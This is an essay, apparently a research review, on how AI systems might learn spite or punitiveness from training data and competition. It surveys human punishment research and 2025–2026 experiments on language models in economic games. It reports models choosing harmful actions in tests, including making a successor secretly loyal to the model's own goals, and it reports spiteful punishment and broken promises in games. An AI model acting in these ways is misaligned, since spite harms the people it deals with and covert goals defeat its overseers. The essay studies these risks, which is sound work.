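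A system could also become spiteful by applying a lesson too widely. Suppose systems learn to cooperate because each would respond to a single defection by never cooperating again. If nobody defects during training, no system carries out this threat. Its harshness therefore never lowers their rewards, and training does not moderate it. If somebody then defected by mistake after release, the systems would respond by permanently refusing to cooperate.

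Commitment and competition require systems to interact with one another during training, whereas imitation requires only human examples. Research on human punishment therefore applies most directly to imitation.

### How a system could learn spite by imitation

In imitation training, each example pairs a situation with what a person did in it. The system predicts an action, and training adjusts the system to make the person's choice more probable. Suppose that in one example, a responder in the ultimatum game refuses 2 of 10 coins from a stranger she will never meet again. A system that predicted everyone would take the money would get this example wrong, and training would make it assign a higher probability to refusal.

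Several rules would predict her refusal equally well: "refuse a share below a quarter", "refuse to end up with much less than the other person" and "make unfair people worse off". Only the last describes a wish to do harm, and this example gives no reason to favour it over the others. What the system learns depends on its other training examples and on which rules it learns most easily.

Developers also train systems on human judgements by asking people which of two responses is better. If these people tend to prefer responses in which a cheat gets a harsh punishment, a system may infer that people want harshness in general. That inference could be wrong, since someone who enjoys a revenge story may not want revenge from an assistant.

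A system can predict vengeful people without being vengeful. In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, a language model learns to continue text by many kinds of authors. Anthropic describes the resulting model as having a repertoire of characters based on real people, fictional characters and AI systems. Post-training, which comes later, refines one of these characters, the assistant that users talk to. On this view, a model trained on text about feuds can portray people who feud, and the risk is that the assistant acquires some of their habits.

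Models pick up the human pattern of refusing offers. In *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans* (2022), responders simulated by one large model accepted and refused offers about as often as people do, while the size of the offer made no difference to those simulated by smaller models. But these models may have been trained on descriptions of the experiment. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) suggests this as a possible reason why emotions affected models' refusals much as they affect people's.

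People can learn to punish from examples too. In *Advantageous and disadvantageous inequality aversion can be taught through vicarious learning* (2024), participants learned the preferences of a "teacher" and became more likely to refuse unfair offers. They learned to refuse offers that unfairly favoured them only when the teacher objected to those as well. This suggests that people who learn by imitation adopt the pattern they are shown, but it gives little evidence about how a machine would generalise.

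### What each account predicts about the records

If people punish for different reasons, different events should precede the harm in the records. The table lists inferences from the motives researchers have proposed, not findings about real training data.

| If people mostly punish for | Harm in the records would follow | A system that copied the pattern might harm |
|---|---|---|
| Norm enforcement | Broken rules, whoever the victim was | Anyone who breaks a rule, even a bad rule |
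| Deterrence | Personal injury by someone likely to do it again | Offenders, but only where harm could change their conduct |
| Revenge | Personal injury, even at a last meeting | Anyone who has wronged it, with nothing to gain |
| Equality | Differences in payoff | People with more, even if they came by it honestly |
| Competition | Chances to gain on a rival | Innocent rivals, when harm is cheap |
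| Reputation | The presence of an audience | Offenders, more severely when others are watching |

When an AI system learns from a person's decisions, her motive for punishing matters more than the evolutionary history of punishment. The system would learn to punish when she does, regardless of how punishing once benefited her ancestors.

What an AI system learns about punishment depends on whose writing it is trained on. Most written records come from large societies, where Marlowe and colleagues found more punishment on behalf of strangers than in small ones. Text from cities like Boston might contain little punishment of cooperators, and text from cities like Muscat might contain more. These are inferences, since students who fine strangers in a laboratory may write about different things.

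Macé and colleagues think that a general wish to harm others is rare in humans, that hostility towards outsiders is more common, and that the wish to punish wrongdoers is ubiquitous. If they are right, an AI system that copied people would be more likely to learn vengefulness than malice towards everyone. It would also learn from the many people who let offences go unpunished.

### When the records fit two motives equally well

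Suppose a system learns from records of 1,000 thefts. In each case the thief and the victim start with 50 coins, the thief takes 20, and the victim pays 10 to destroy 30 of the thief's coins. The system could learn either "harm anyone who robs you" or "harm anyone who has more than you". Both rules predict all 1,000 decisions, because the theft left every thief richer than his victim.

The revenge rule and the equality rule make different predictions only when a thief stays poorer than his victim, as in the 2026 study with six games. In that case, the revenge rule predicts that the victim will fine the thief, and the equality rule predicts that she won't. More records of thieves who end up richer than their victims would not help to decide between the rules.

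A few informative cases may not be enough. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 thieves had stayed poorer, and their victims had fined 15 of them. The revenge rule would be wrong 5 times and the equality rule 15 times, a difference of just 10 mistakes in 1,000. If the system found the equality rule easier to learn, it might learn that one anyway.

The two rules could lead the system to harm different people. A system that had learned the revenge rule might harm a poor man who had taken something from it. One that had learned the equality rule would leave him alone but might harm a stranger who had merely been lucky. Developers could tell which rule the system had learned by testing it on both cases, even if the training data were consistent with either rule.

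### Who gets into the record

Text on the internet could also overstate how often people retaliate, because a person who lets an offence pass seldom has much to write about. In the staged offences at the Athens underground station, bystanders punished 35 of 300 (12%). If people were ten times as likely to write about an offence when somebody had punished it, 57% of the written accounts would describe a punishment.

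Outrage online poses a similar sampling problem. Angry comments and the angry replies to them become part of the text, while readers who move on without commenting add nothing. An online rebuke is also less risky for its author than a rebuke on an escalator, because the offender can't hit back. Text from online arguments may therefore overstate how ready people are to punish when they have something to lose.

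Other kinds of text could have the opposite effect. Religious teaching often urges forgiveness, many novels show revenge ending badly, and court judgments explain why a penalty should not exceed the offence. These examples show how a collection of text could exaggerate retaliation, but they don't show that any real collection does.

To measure the problem, researchers would have to estimate how many offences people let pass as well as how many they punished. Counting angry words would not distinguish the motives, so they would also need to record who was richer, who was watching and whether the offender could learn of the punishment. Macé and colleagues suggest that studying human spite could alert developers to spiteful tendencies in training data, but they did not measure any. Taylor's *Measurement Research Agenda*, also from the centre, proposes measuring AI systems themselves for properties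 that make them prone to conflict. The centre's *Model Persona Research Agenda* emphasises spitefulness, sadism and punitiveness in language models.

### People who know they are training a machine

People may also change their behaviour when they know that a machine will learn from it. In *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023) had 213 people respond to 24 proposals for dividing $10. Half the proposals came from an AI and half from other people. The researchers told about half the participants that their answers would train an AI they would face in a later session. These participants refused more offers of $1 to $3 than the control group, but no more of the larger offers.

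Turning down $3 could cost participants at most 15 cents, because they were paid only 5% of what they had earned in one randomly chosen round. They could also hope that the AI would make them better offers in the later session, where the bonus was larger.

In a second experiment, with 335 people, some participants learned that only others would face the AI they trained. They refused unfair offers about as often as people training an AI they would face themselves, and more often than the control group. These additional refusals look like altruistic punishment, since any benefit would go to strangers. But Treiman and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have hoped others would train a fair AI for them in return.

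Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024) confirmed the pattern in five experiments, reported in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*. People who had trained an AI still behaved differently in a later session, even after learning that their answers would no longer train anything. Kool warned in WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI* that participants may not have been thinking about future consequences. The instructions may simply have brought out their usual dislike of unfair offers.

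In the 2024 experiments, participants believed they were training a proposer. A proposer that learns from refusals should make fairer offers, but a system that copied the refusals would learn to punish. In *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025), participants trained an AI to respond to offers, either their own or other participants'. Someone who expected to make offers to this AI would profit if it accepted low ones. She could teach it to do so by accepting low offers herself, which also earned her more immediately. Participants nevertheless refused unfair offers.

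Treiman and colleagues conclude that people who train AI rely more on intuition than on calculation. Some participants may also have wanted the AI to insist on fair treatment. Whatever their reasons, participants gave the AI examples of costly punishment when accepting the offer would have paid them more. Developers who collect people's decisions for training may therefore record more punishment than those people would carry out if they didn't know they were training an AI.

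Some users try to make an AI system behave badly. In 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from conversations on Twitter, and shut it down within 16 hours because users had deliberately taught it to post racist and sexist messages.

### Evidence that pretraining text shapes behaviour

All this matters only if the text a model is trained on affects how it later behaves. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested this with text about AI. They trained four versions of a small language model that differed only in the text about AI they were given. One version got ordinary web text, and another got web text with most discussion of AI filtered out. The other two got ordinary text plus millions of artificial documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems behaved badly (for one version) or well (for the other) when the stakes were high.

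The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and had it choose between an acceptable action and a harmful one. In one question, the assistant could make its successor loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to its own. The table gives the percentage of harmful choices before post-training. The artificial documents described situations like those in the first set of questions but not those in the second.

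| What the model read | Situations covered by the documents | Other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

Good examples had a much larger effect than bad ones, and they also affected choices in situations the documents did not cover. The difference persisted after post-training. When the researchers also instructed the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the version trained on documents about well-behaved AI made harmful choices 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the version trained on ordinary text.

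The effects of the bad examples give less support to the worry about spite. The examples raised the rate of harmful choices by only six percentage points, and only in the situations they described. After post-training, the model trained on them made fewer harmful choices than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that post-training may correct bad behaviour more easily when a model has been trained on many examples of it.

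The study used text about AI, and its results may not apply to text about human spite. A model acting as an AI assistant may draw heavily on stories about AI assistants and hardly at all on stories about quarrelling neighbours. The models were also far smaller than leading systems, and they chose between two written answers without having to act on them. Still, the results are evidence against the idea that post-training erases whatever a model learned earlier. To test whether text about human vengeance has the same effect, developers could repeat the experiment with documents about people who take revenge and people who refrain.

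### Changing the data and the rewards

Macé and colleagues propose filtering the examples that a system imitates. Tice and colleagues' filter reduced harmful choices, though much less than adding good examples did. It removed neutral and favourable discussion of AI as well as unfavourable discussion, so its effect doesn't show what removing only bad examples would do.

A filter for spite would be harder to build than one for text about AI, most of which can be identified with a list of words. "She made him pay for it" could describe revenge, deterrence or a claim for compensation. If developers removed every account of punishment, they would also remove accounts of people who punished an offender lightly and then made peace. They might do better to add more of these. Many of Tice and colleagues' good examples showed an AI considering a harmful action and then rejecting it. A similar document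 about punishment might describe a victim who could ruin a thief but stops once the thief returns the money.

Harmless-looking data can also have bad effects. In a 2026 interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, the researcher Owain Evans described a model trained on facts such as a person's favourite soup and composer. The facts matched Adolf Hitler, and after training the model began to identify itself as him. A filter for vengeful text would not have removed such facts.

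Developers could also instruct the people who provide examples. Treiman and colleagues' experiments show that people readily change their decisions when they believe a machine will learn from them, so instructions might work. But those participants did not know how the AI would use their answers and had to rely on their own ideas of fairness. With better instructions, people would know whether the system will copy them or learn to bargain with people like them, and when they may punish.

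Asking demonstrators why they punish would be of limited help. In Crockett and colleagues' experiment, what men said about retribution was unrelated to how much they spent on secret fines. Developers would learn more by having demonstrators decide whether to punish a thief who stays poor or an offender who will never learn of the fine. They could then include those decisions in the training data, or leave out demonstrators who punish when it can do no good.

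Another remedy is to reward systems for their own score rather than for beating their opponents. The system that gave up 1 point to take 3 from its rival would then lose a point and gain nothing. The experiment that paid people by rank suggests this is a sound precaution, since participants fined whoever they needed to overtake.

Even when developers judge each system by its own score, systems still compete if only a fixed number are kept. If developers keep the best 10 of 100, for example, a system near the cut-off can gain by damaging a rival. The incentive should be weak, however, because most of the benefit goes to the other competitors, as in Hamilton's theory of spite. Developers could therefore reduce the reward for spite by comparing each system with many others, not just with the opponent it can harm.

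Rewarding absolute success does not address imitation, and filtering human text does not address competition between systems. Macé and colleagues also suggest rewarding systems for benefiting others and deliberately searching for situations that provoke them to cause harm. They don't claim that any of these measures will work. If a system's early habits become lasting goals, developers need to be able to predict which habits will last, but if only the final stage of training matters, removing spite from early training data may achieve little. Tice and colleagues found that good examples worked nearly as well when added only in the last 1% of pretraining, so developers may not need to restart training from scratch.

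### Keeping punishment that deters

An obvious objection to removing punishment from training is that if a system never retaliates, others can cheat it without risk, including systems with much worse aims. In the division of 10 units, a rival that knows its opponent will accept 3 has no reason to offer 5. Evidence from long games supports this concern, since players in them cooperated partly because they could punish.

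Macé and colleagues accept that AI systems should sometimes punish, but want them to do it to deter offenders rather than from a desire to see them suffer. They doubt that removing spite would make a system much easier to exploit, because opponents might not know it had become less spiteful or might already have settled on a strategy. They also expect their remedies to matter most where developers have failed to give a system good aims, and nobody needs to protect such a system from exploitation.

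The argument about what opponents know is in tension with the commitment route. If opponents can't tell whether a system is spiteful, spite can't make them give way, so training wouldn't favour it for that reason. The two claims could both be true if opponents can learn whether a system is spiteful during training but not after release. Otherwise, a system whose spite helps it bargain would bargain less well without it.

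Deterrence doesn't require a wish to harm. Anger makes people's threats believable, but developers could instead commit an AI system in advance to imposing a limited penalty for certain offences and stopping when the offender makes amends. If others knew this rule and believed the system would follow it, the rule could deter offences as well as anger does, with less risk of a feud. Macé and colleagues consider such a policy but warn that it may be difficult to train.

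The rule would also make spite harder to detect. A system that followed it would punish an offender even at their last meeting, because people would be more likely to cheat then if they expected no punishment. Punishing in the last round is therefore weak evidence of spite in such a system. Secret punishment is a better test, as it was with Crockett and colleagues' participants. If a system accepts a loss to harm an offender when neither he nor anyone else can ever find out, vengefulness or a badly learned rule becomes the more likely explanation.

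## How language models behave when they can punish, 2025–2026

Since 2025, several researchers have had language models play the games used to study punishment in people. The prompt gives the rules, the other players' moves and the number of points the model would give up to fine someone, and the model outputs a choice. A model that punishes as people do may have learned this from human writing in general or from accounts of these games, or its developers may have changed its behaviour in later training. The points are only numbers in a prompt, so punishment is costly to the model only under the rules of the game.

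### Punishing every unequal split

In *Outraged AI*, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2025) compared four models (GPT-3.5, o3-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1) with 1,017 Chinese adults in a third-party game. Each model played the game once as each participant, after reading that person's age, gender and scores on five psychological questionnaires.

In each of 60 rounds, an allocator divided 30 points with a recipient, in splits ranging from 15–15 to 20–10. A witness had 10 points and could give up a stated number of them, between 0 and 9, to reduce the allocator's points to zero. Witnesses rated how pleasant and how intense their feelings were before and after deciding.

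People punished more as the split became more unequal, and less as the price of punishing rose. All four models punished more often than people did. The odds of punishing were about 12 times as high for o3-mini as for a person, and about 45 times as high for DeepSeek-R1. The models' punishment jumped when the split moved from 15–15 to 16–14, then stayed high at more unequal splits. The price generally affected the models less than it affected people, and GPT-3.5 punished more when punishing cost more.

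The jump at 16–14 helps narrow down the motives that would explain such behaviour in a person. A competitive witness would also punish an allocator who split the points equally, since the allocator would have 15 points and the witness only 10. An egalitarian would leave the 16–14 split alone, because reducing the allocator to zero would widen the gap between allocator and recipient from 2 points to 14. The models' choices look most like norm enforcement, but the severity of the punishment barely depends on how unfair the split is.

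Reported unpleasant feelings were more closely linked to punishment in the models than in people, except in GPT-3.5. The correlation between pleasantness and punishment among unequal splits was −0.73 for o3-mini and −0.19 for people. In a second experiment, models and people both punished more when they had to report their feelings. Liu and colleagues conclude that emotion-like states guide the models' decisions, and that the models did not merely inherit the link from their training text.

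That conclusion goes too far. The experiment shows that asking these models about feelings changes what they do, but a pattern learned from human text could produce the same change. A model's earlier answers become part of the text it continues, and people in stories and news reports often punish when they are upset. Once a model has written that an unfair split feels like −70, punishment is a natural next step.

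This is the closest comparison between models and people in any of the studies, because both played the same game. But the people's points were worth a little money. A person who never punished would have earned 6 yuan over the 60 rounds.

### Models that reason before answering

Reasoning models work through intermediate steps before they answer. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) tested whether this makes them less willing to cooperate and punish. It compared reasoning and ordinary models from four companies, running each game 100 times per model.

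In the witness game, everyone starts with 100 points. One player then takes from another, gaining 30 points while the victim loses 50. The model can give up 6 points to take 30 from the thief, or do nothing. In the victim game, the model is told that it gave its partner 50 points, that the experimenter doubled them, and that the partner gave nothing back. The model can again give up 6 points to take 30 from the partner, or do nothing. The table also includes a one-round public goods game and the smallest share the model would accept in the ultimatum game.

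| Model | Contributed to the public good | Punished as a victim | Punished as a witness | Smallest acceptable share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 96% | 13% | 98% | 10% |
| o1 (reasoning) | 20% | 4% | 59% | 7% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 100% | 100% | 100% | 9% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (reasoning) | 2% | 74% | 81% | 8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 23% | 90% | 95% | 10% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 0% | 79% | 100% | 22% |

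The reasoning models contributed less in every pair, but the results for punishment were mixed. In the OpenAI and Google pairs, the reasoning model punished less in all three games. DeepSeek-R1 punished less than DeepSeek-V3 as a victim but slightly more as a witness, and it demanded a larger share in the ultimatum game. Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed the same mixed pattern when Li and Shirado switched on its extended thinking.

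DeepSeek-R1 never contributed to the public good, yet it punished the thief in every trial. It therefore did not show the link between cooperation and punishment that strong reciprocity assumes and that appeared among the Tokyo residents who punished as witnesses.

GPT-4o punished far more as a witness than as a victim, but it was responding to a theft when it was a witness and only to a failure to give when it was a victim. The result is not comparable with Fehr and Fischbacher's finding that human victims spent more on punishment than witnesses did, because their victims and witnesses responded to the same offence.

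### When models can also reward

Both games offered only a choice between doing harm and doing nothing, a design that Watson and colleagues criticised in experiments on human spite. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) also let models reward each other. Seven copies of the same model played a public goods game for 15 rounds. In every round, each copy chose between a group that allowed fines and rewards and a group that allowed neither. Each token spent on a fine took three from the target, the usual ratio, and each token spent on a reward gave the target one. Most models played the game five times, but o1-preview and one version of o3-mini played only once.

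In the human experiment that inspired this one, people imposed 1.66 fines for every reward. Every model used more rewards than fines. GPT-4o used rewards almost exclusively, although it had fined the thief in 98 of Li and Shirado's 100 trials. DeepSeek-V3 imposed about one fine for every 20 rewards, and Llama 3.3 70B about one for every 17. The highest ratio was 0.88 fines per reward, for o3-mini on its high reasoning setting.

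Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues see this as a fundamental difference from people. The models may also have had less to punish, since every copy of GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B contributed more than 5 tokens out of 20 in every round. A fairer comparison would place a few programmed free riders in every group and record how the models treated them.

Models also seem reluctant to propose this kind of punishment. In *Internal vs. External* (2026), language-model agents deliberated about the rules for their own games in 30 runs. They often suggested penalties, but always for an administrator to impose, and never proposed that members pay to punish one another. Many human communities have also assigned enforcement to particular people, as the villages of Trentino did with their guards.

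### Refusing low offers

Araujo and Uhlig (2026), in *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, had six models play both roles in the ultimatum game. The amount to divide ranged from $10 to $10,000. Each player was either a human or an AI, and when the model's side was human, the model advised that player instead of playing. They ran each combination at least 50 times, starting afresh each time, and discarded incomplete or inconsistent answers.

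| Model | Average share offered | Average smallest acceptable share |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 7.5% | 0.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.1% | 10.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.2% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B version) | 33.1% | 16.5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 67.9% | 36.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 62.3% | 46.7% |

Human responders are very likely to refuse offers of less than 25%. Four of the six models would on average accept less than that, and GPT-5 mini would accept practically anything. Llama 3.2 3B accepted only offers of at least half if either player was human, but would accept very little when both were AIs. For three models, the smallest acceptable share fell by 5 to 7 percentage points each time the amount being split grew tenfold. GPT-5 mini's answer did not depend on the amount.

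Because of these differences, no single average describes how "AI" responds to an unfair offer. The models also only stated a minimum acceptable offer. None had to reject an actual offer, and neither their answers nor their advice affected anyone's income.

### Fining the most generous player

Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, used the rules from Herrmann and colleagues' 16-city experiment to test six sizes of Qwen 2.5, from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Each setting had 24 groups, each consisting of copies of the same model.

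The last two columns of the table show how many more punishment points a player received for each extra token contributed. A positive number means that generous players were punished more.

| Model size | Final contribution, no punishment | Final contribution, punishment | Extra points per token, all rounds | Extra points per token, round 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 9.8 | 9.5 | 0.07 | 0.13 |
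| 1.5B | 13.0 | 10.8 | 0.62 | 1.41 |
| 3B | 11.5 | 9.1 | −0.01 | 0.01 |
| 7B | 15.6 | 13.6 | 0.54 | −0.54 |
| 14B | 12.5 | 10.3 | 0.41 | 1.04 |
| 32B | 8.0 | 7.5 | −0.25 | −0.30 |

The models with 1.5 and 14 billion parameters punished high contributors heavily in the first round, before anyone had been fined, so they could not have been retaliating. The 7-billion-parameter model also punished high contributors more over the whole game, but in the first round it punished low contributors more. The largest model punished low contributors more throughout.

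Teo compares this with the antisocial punishment that Herrmann and colleagues found. But whether a fine is antisocial depends on what the punisher contributed, which Teo's figures do not show. A player who gave 20 tokens might have fined one who gave 15.

Teo treats the pattern as a secondary finding that needs replication, because its direction changes with the size of the model and it shifts considerably with the wording of the prompt. Different versions of the prompt called the fine a punishment, a deduction, a fee or points. The software that read the models' answers also recorded a zero whenever it found no number, so the models may have punished more than the results show.

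The models also showed no sign of revenge. The correlation between the fines a player received in one round and those it imposed in the next was close to zero at every size. But the punishment prompt that Teo reproduces lists only the current round's contributions, not earlier fines, and doesn't explain what the pot is for. Unless the models could still see the earlier instructions, they had no information to base revenge on and little reason to regard a low contribution as an offence.

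The option to punish slightly lowered final contributions at every size. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) found something similar in a nearly identical game. Final contributions fell significantly in four of the nine models for which he could make the comparison, in one case by more than half of the endowment. Contributions tended to fall most in the models that spent most on punishment. Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 14B never punished, and their contributions did not change.

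Punishment also had no significant effect on people's contributions in five of the 16 cities, so the models' failure to respond to it does not by itself distinguish them from people. The difference is that people's contributions usually decline when nobody can punish, whereas most of the models in both studies kept theirs steady or raised them, so punishment had no decline to prevent.

### The strongest models of 2026

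None of these punishment experiments tested the leading models of late 2026. The newest model tested was GPT-5 mini, a small model from a 2025 family, and both 2026 studies of the public goods game used open models small enough to run on a researcher's own equipment.

The closest evidence on larger recent models is about broken promises. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) had nine models announce what they would do in six one-shot games and then choose. One measure was how often a model broke its word in a way that left both itself and the group worse off. With five players, GPT-5 did this in 3% of cases on average, Gemini 3 Flash in 5% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 13%. None of the nine did it in the public goods game. The payoffs resemble those of spite, but the models were not responding to an offence or choosing a victim, and some of these choices were probably mistakes.

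### Four explanations and how to separate them

Models might punish because they imitate people, because they recall published experiments, because of their later training, or because they misread the rules. Each explanation could be tested in a different way.

| Explanation | Test | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of people | Train models on text that differs only in its accounts of punishment | The models punish differently |
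| Recall of experiments | Change the payoffs of a well-known game | The model repeats the published result |
| Later training | Ask the same questions before and after it | The pattern appears only afterwards |
| Misreading | Turn the fine into a gift | The model gives points to the same players as before |

Araujo and Uhlig think that copying the experimental literature played little or no role in the models' choices, because that literature seldom came up in their explanations. This evidence is weak because, as Araujo and Uhlig warn, a model's stated reasons may not be what produced its answer. GPT-5 mini may also have been reproducing a different literature, since its explanations followed the argument in game theory textbooks that a rational responder accepts any positive offer.

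Bin Tareaf tested recall directly by changing the payoffs. In his version of the ultimatum game, the players divide 100 points, and a responder who refuses gets 40. A responder offered 37 should refuse, but one that repeats the usual human pattern will accept, because people seldom refuse offers of more than about a third of the total. Only offers between 30 and 40 separate the two explanations, because both predict refusal below 30 and acceptance above 40.

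Only one of the 12 models, a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, set its threshold correctly. It was the only reasoning model in the study. Qwen3 32B refused offers up to 30 and accepted 33 and 37, as it would if it were recalling the human result. Qwen3 8B accepted every offer, even 10 points when refusing would have earned it 40. In the ordinary game, Gemma 2 and Qwen 1.5 refused nearly everything, including equal splits. Neither imitation nor recall would produce that, so these models had probably not understood the game.

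Small changes in presentation can matter just as much. Swapping the order of the two options in a prisoner's dilemma reduced Qwen3 14B's cooperation by 58 percentage points. In Li and Shirado's prompts, punishing was always Option A, so the order can't explain why GPT-4o punished in one game and not in the other, but it may have affected how often each model punished.

A gift version of Teo's game would be a simple way to check whether the 1.5-billion-parameter model misread the original. The model would see the same contributions, but each point would give the target 3 tokens instead of taking 3. If it still assigned most points to the highest contributor, it was probably writing large numbers next to large numbers, or treating the points as marks out of ten. If it switched to the lowest contributor, it was responding to the harm that points did in the original game.

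### Comparing a model before and after later training

Some evidence suggests that later training changes how models play. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026), versions of Qwen3, Olmo 3 and Llama 3 predicted people's choices in psychological experiments less accurately after later training. Teo found that, after later training, Qwen 2.5 contributed more in the first round. *Coopshift* (2026) compares successive training stages of released models on cooperation. None of the three compares punishment before and after later training.

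Comparing a model straight from pretraining with its later versions needs care, because the pretrained model may not answer questions. Teo gave the pretrained models an unfinished sentence to complete and the later versions an instruction, so part of the difference could come from the prompts. In the study of psychological experiments, the later versions predicted people less well with the usual chat formatting than without it. Researchers should give both versions exactly the same text.

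If a model punished unequal splits only after the training that follows pretraining, its developers' choices would be the likely cause. If it already did so before, the habit came from pretraining, either through imitation of ordinary human quarrels or through recall of experiments. Testing the model with altered payoffs as well would help to separate these two explanations. A model that imitates quarrels should still punish in an unfamiliar game with an unfamiliar story, whereas one that memorised experiments should punish mainly in games that resemble them.

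The models could be imitating human writing even though they punish regardless of price, whereas people punish less when it costs more. People sacrifice little when they rebuke others online, so a model trained on many such rebukes could learn to punish at any price, which would match how people write but not how they behave.

Only changing the training text would settle this. Researchers could train several copies of a small model on the same text, except that one copy's text would omit descriptions of economic games and another's would omit everyday accounts of revenge. All the copies would then play the witness game at different prices. A control copy, trained with the same amount of unrelated text removed, would show whether removing any text at all caused the difference. Tice and colleagues' experiment with text about AI shows that such a study is feasible with small models. Another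 copy could be trained on added stories in which punishers suffer heavy losses for punishing. If only that copy became sensitive to the price, it would be strong evidence that the others ignored the price because of their training text.
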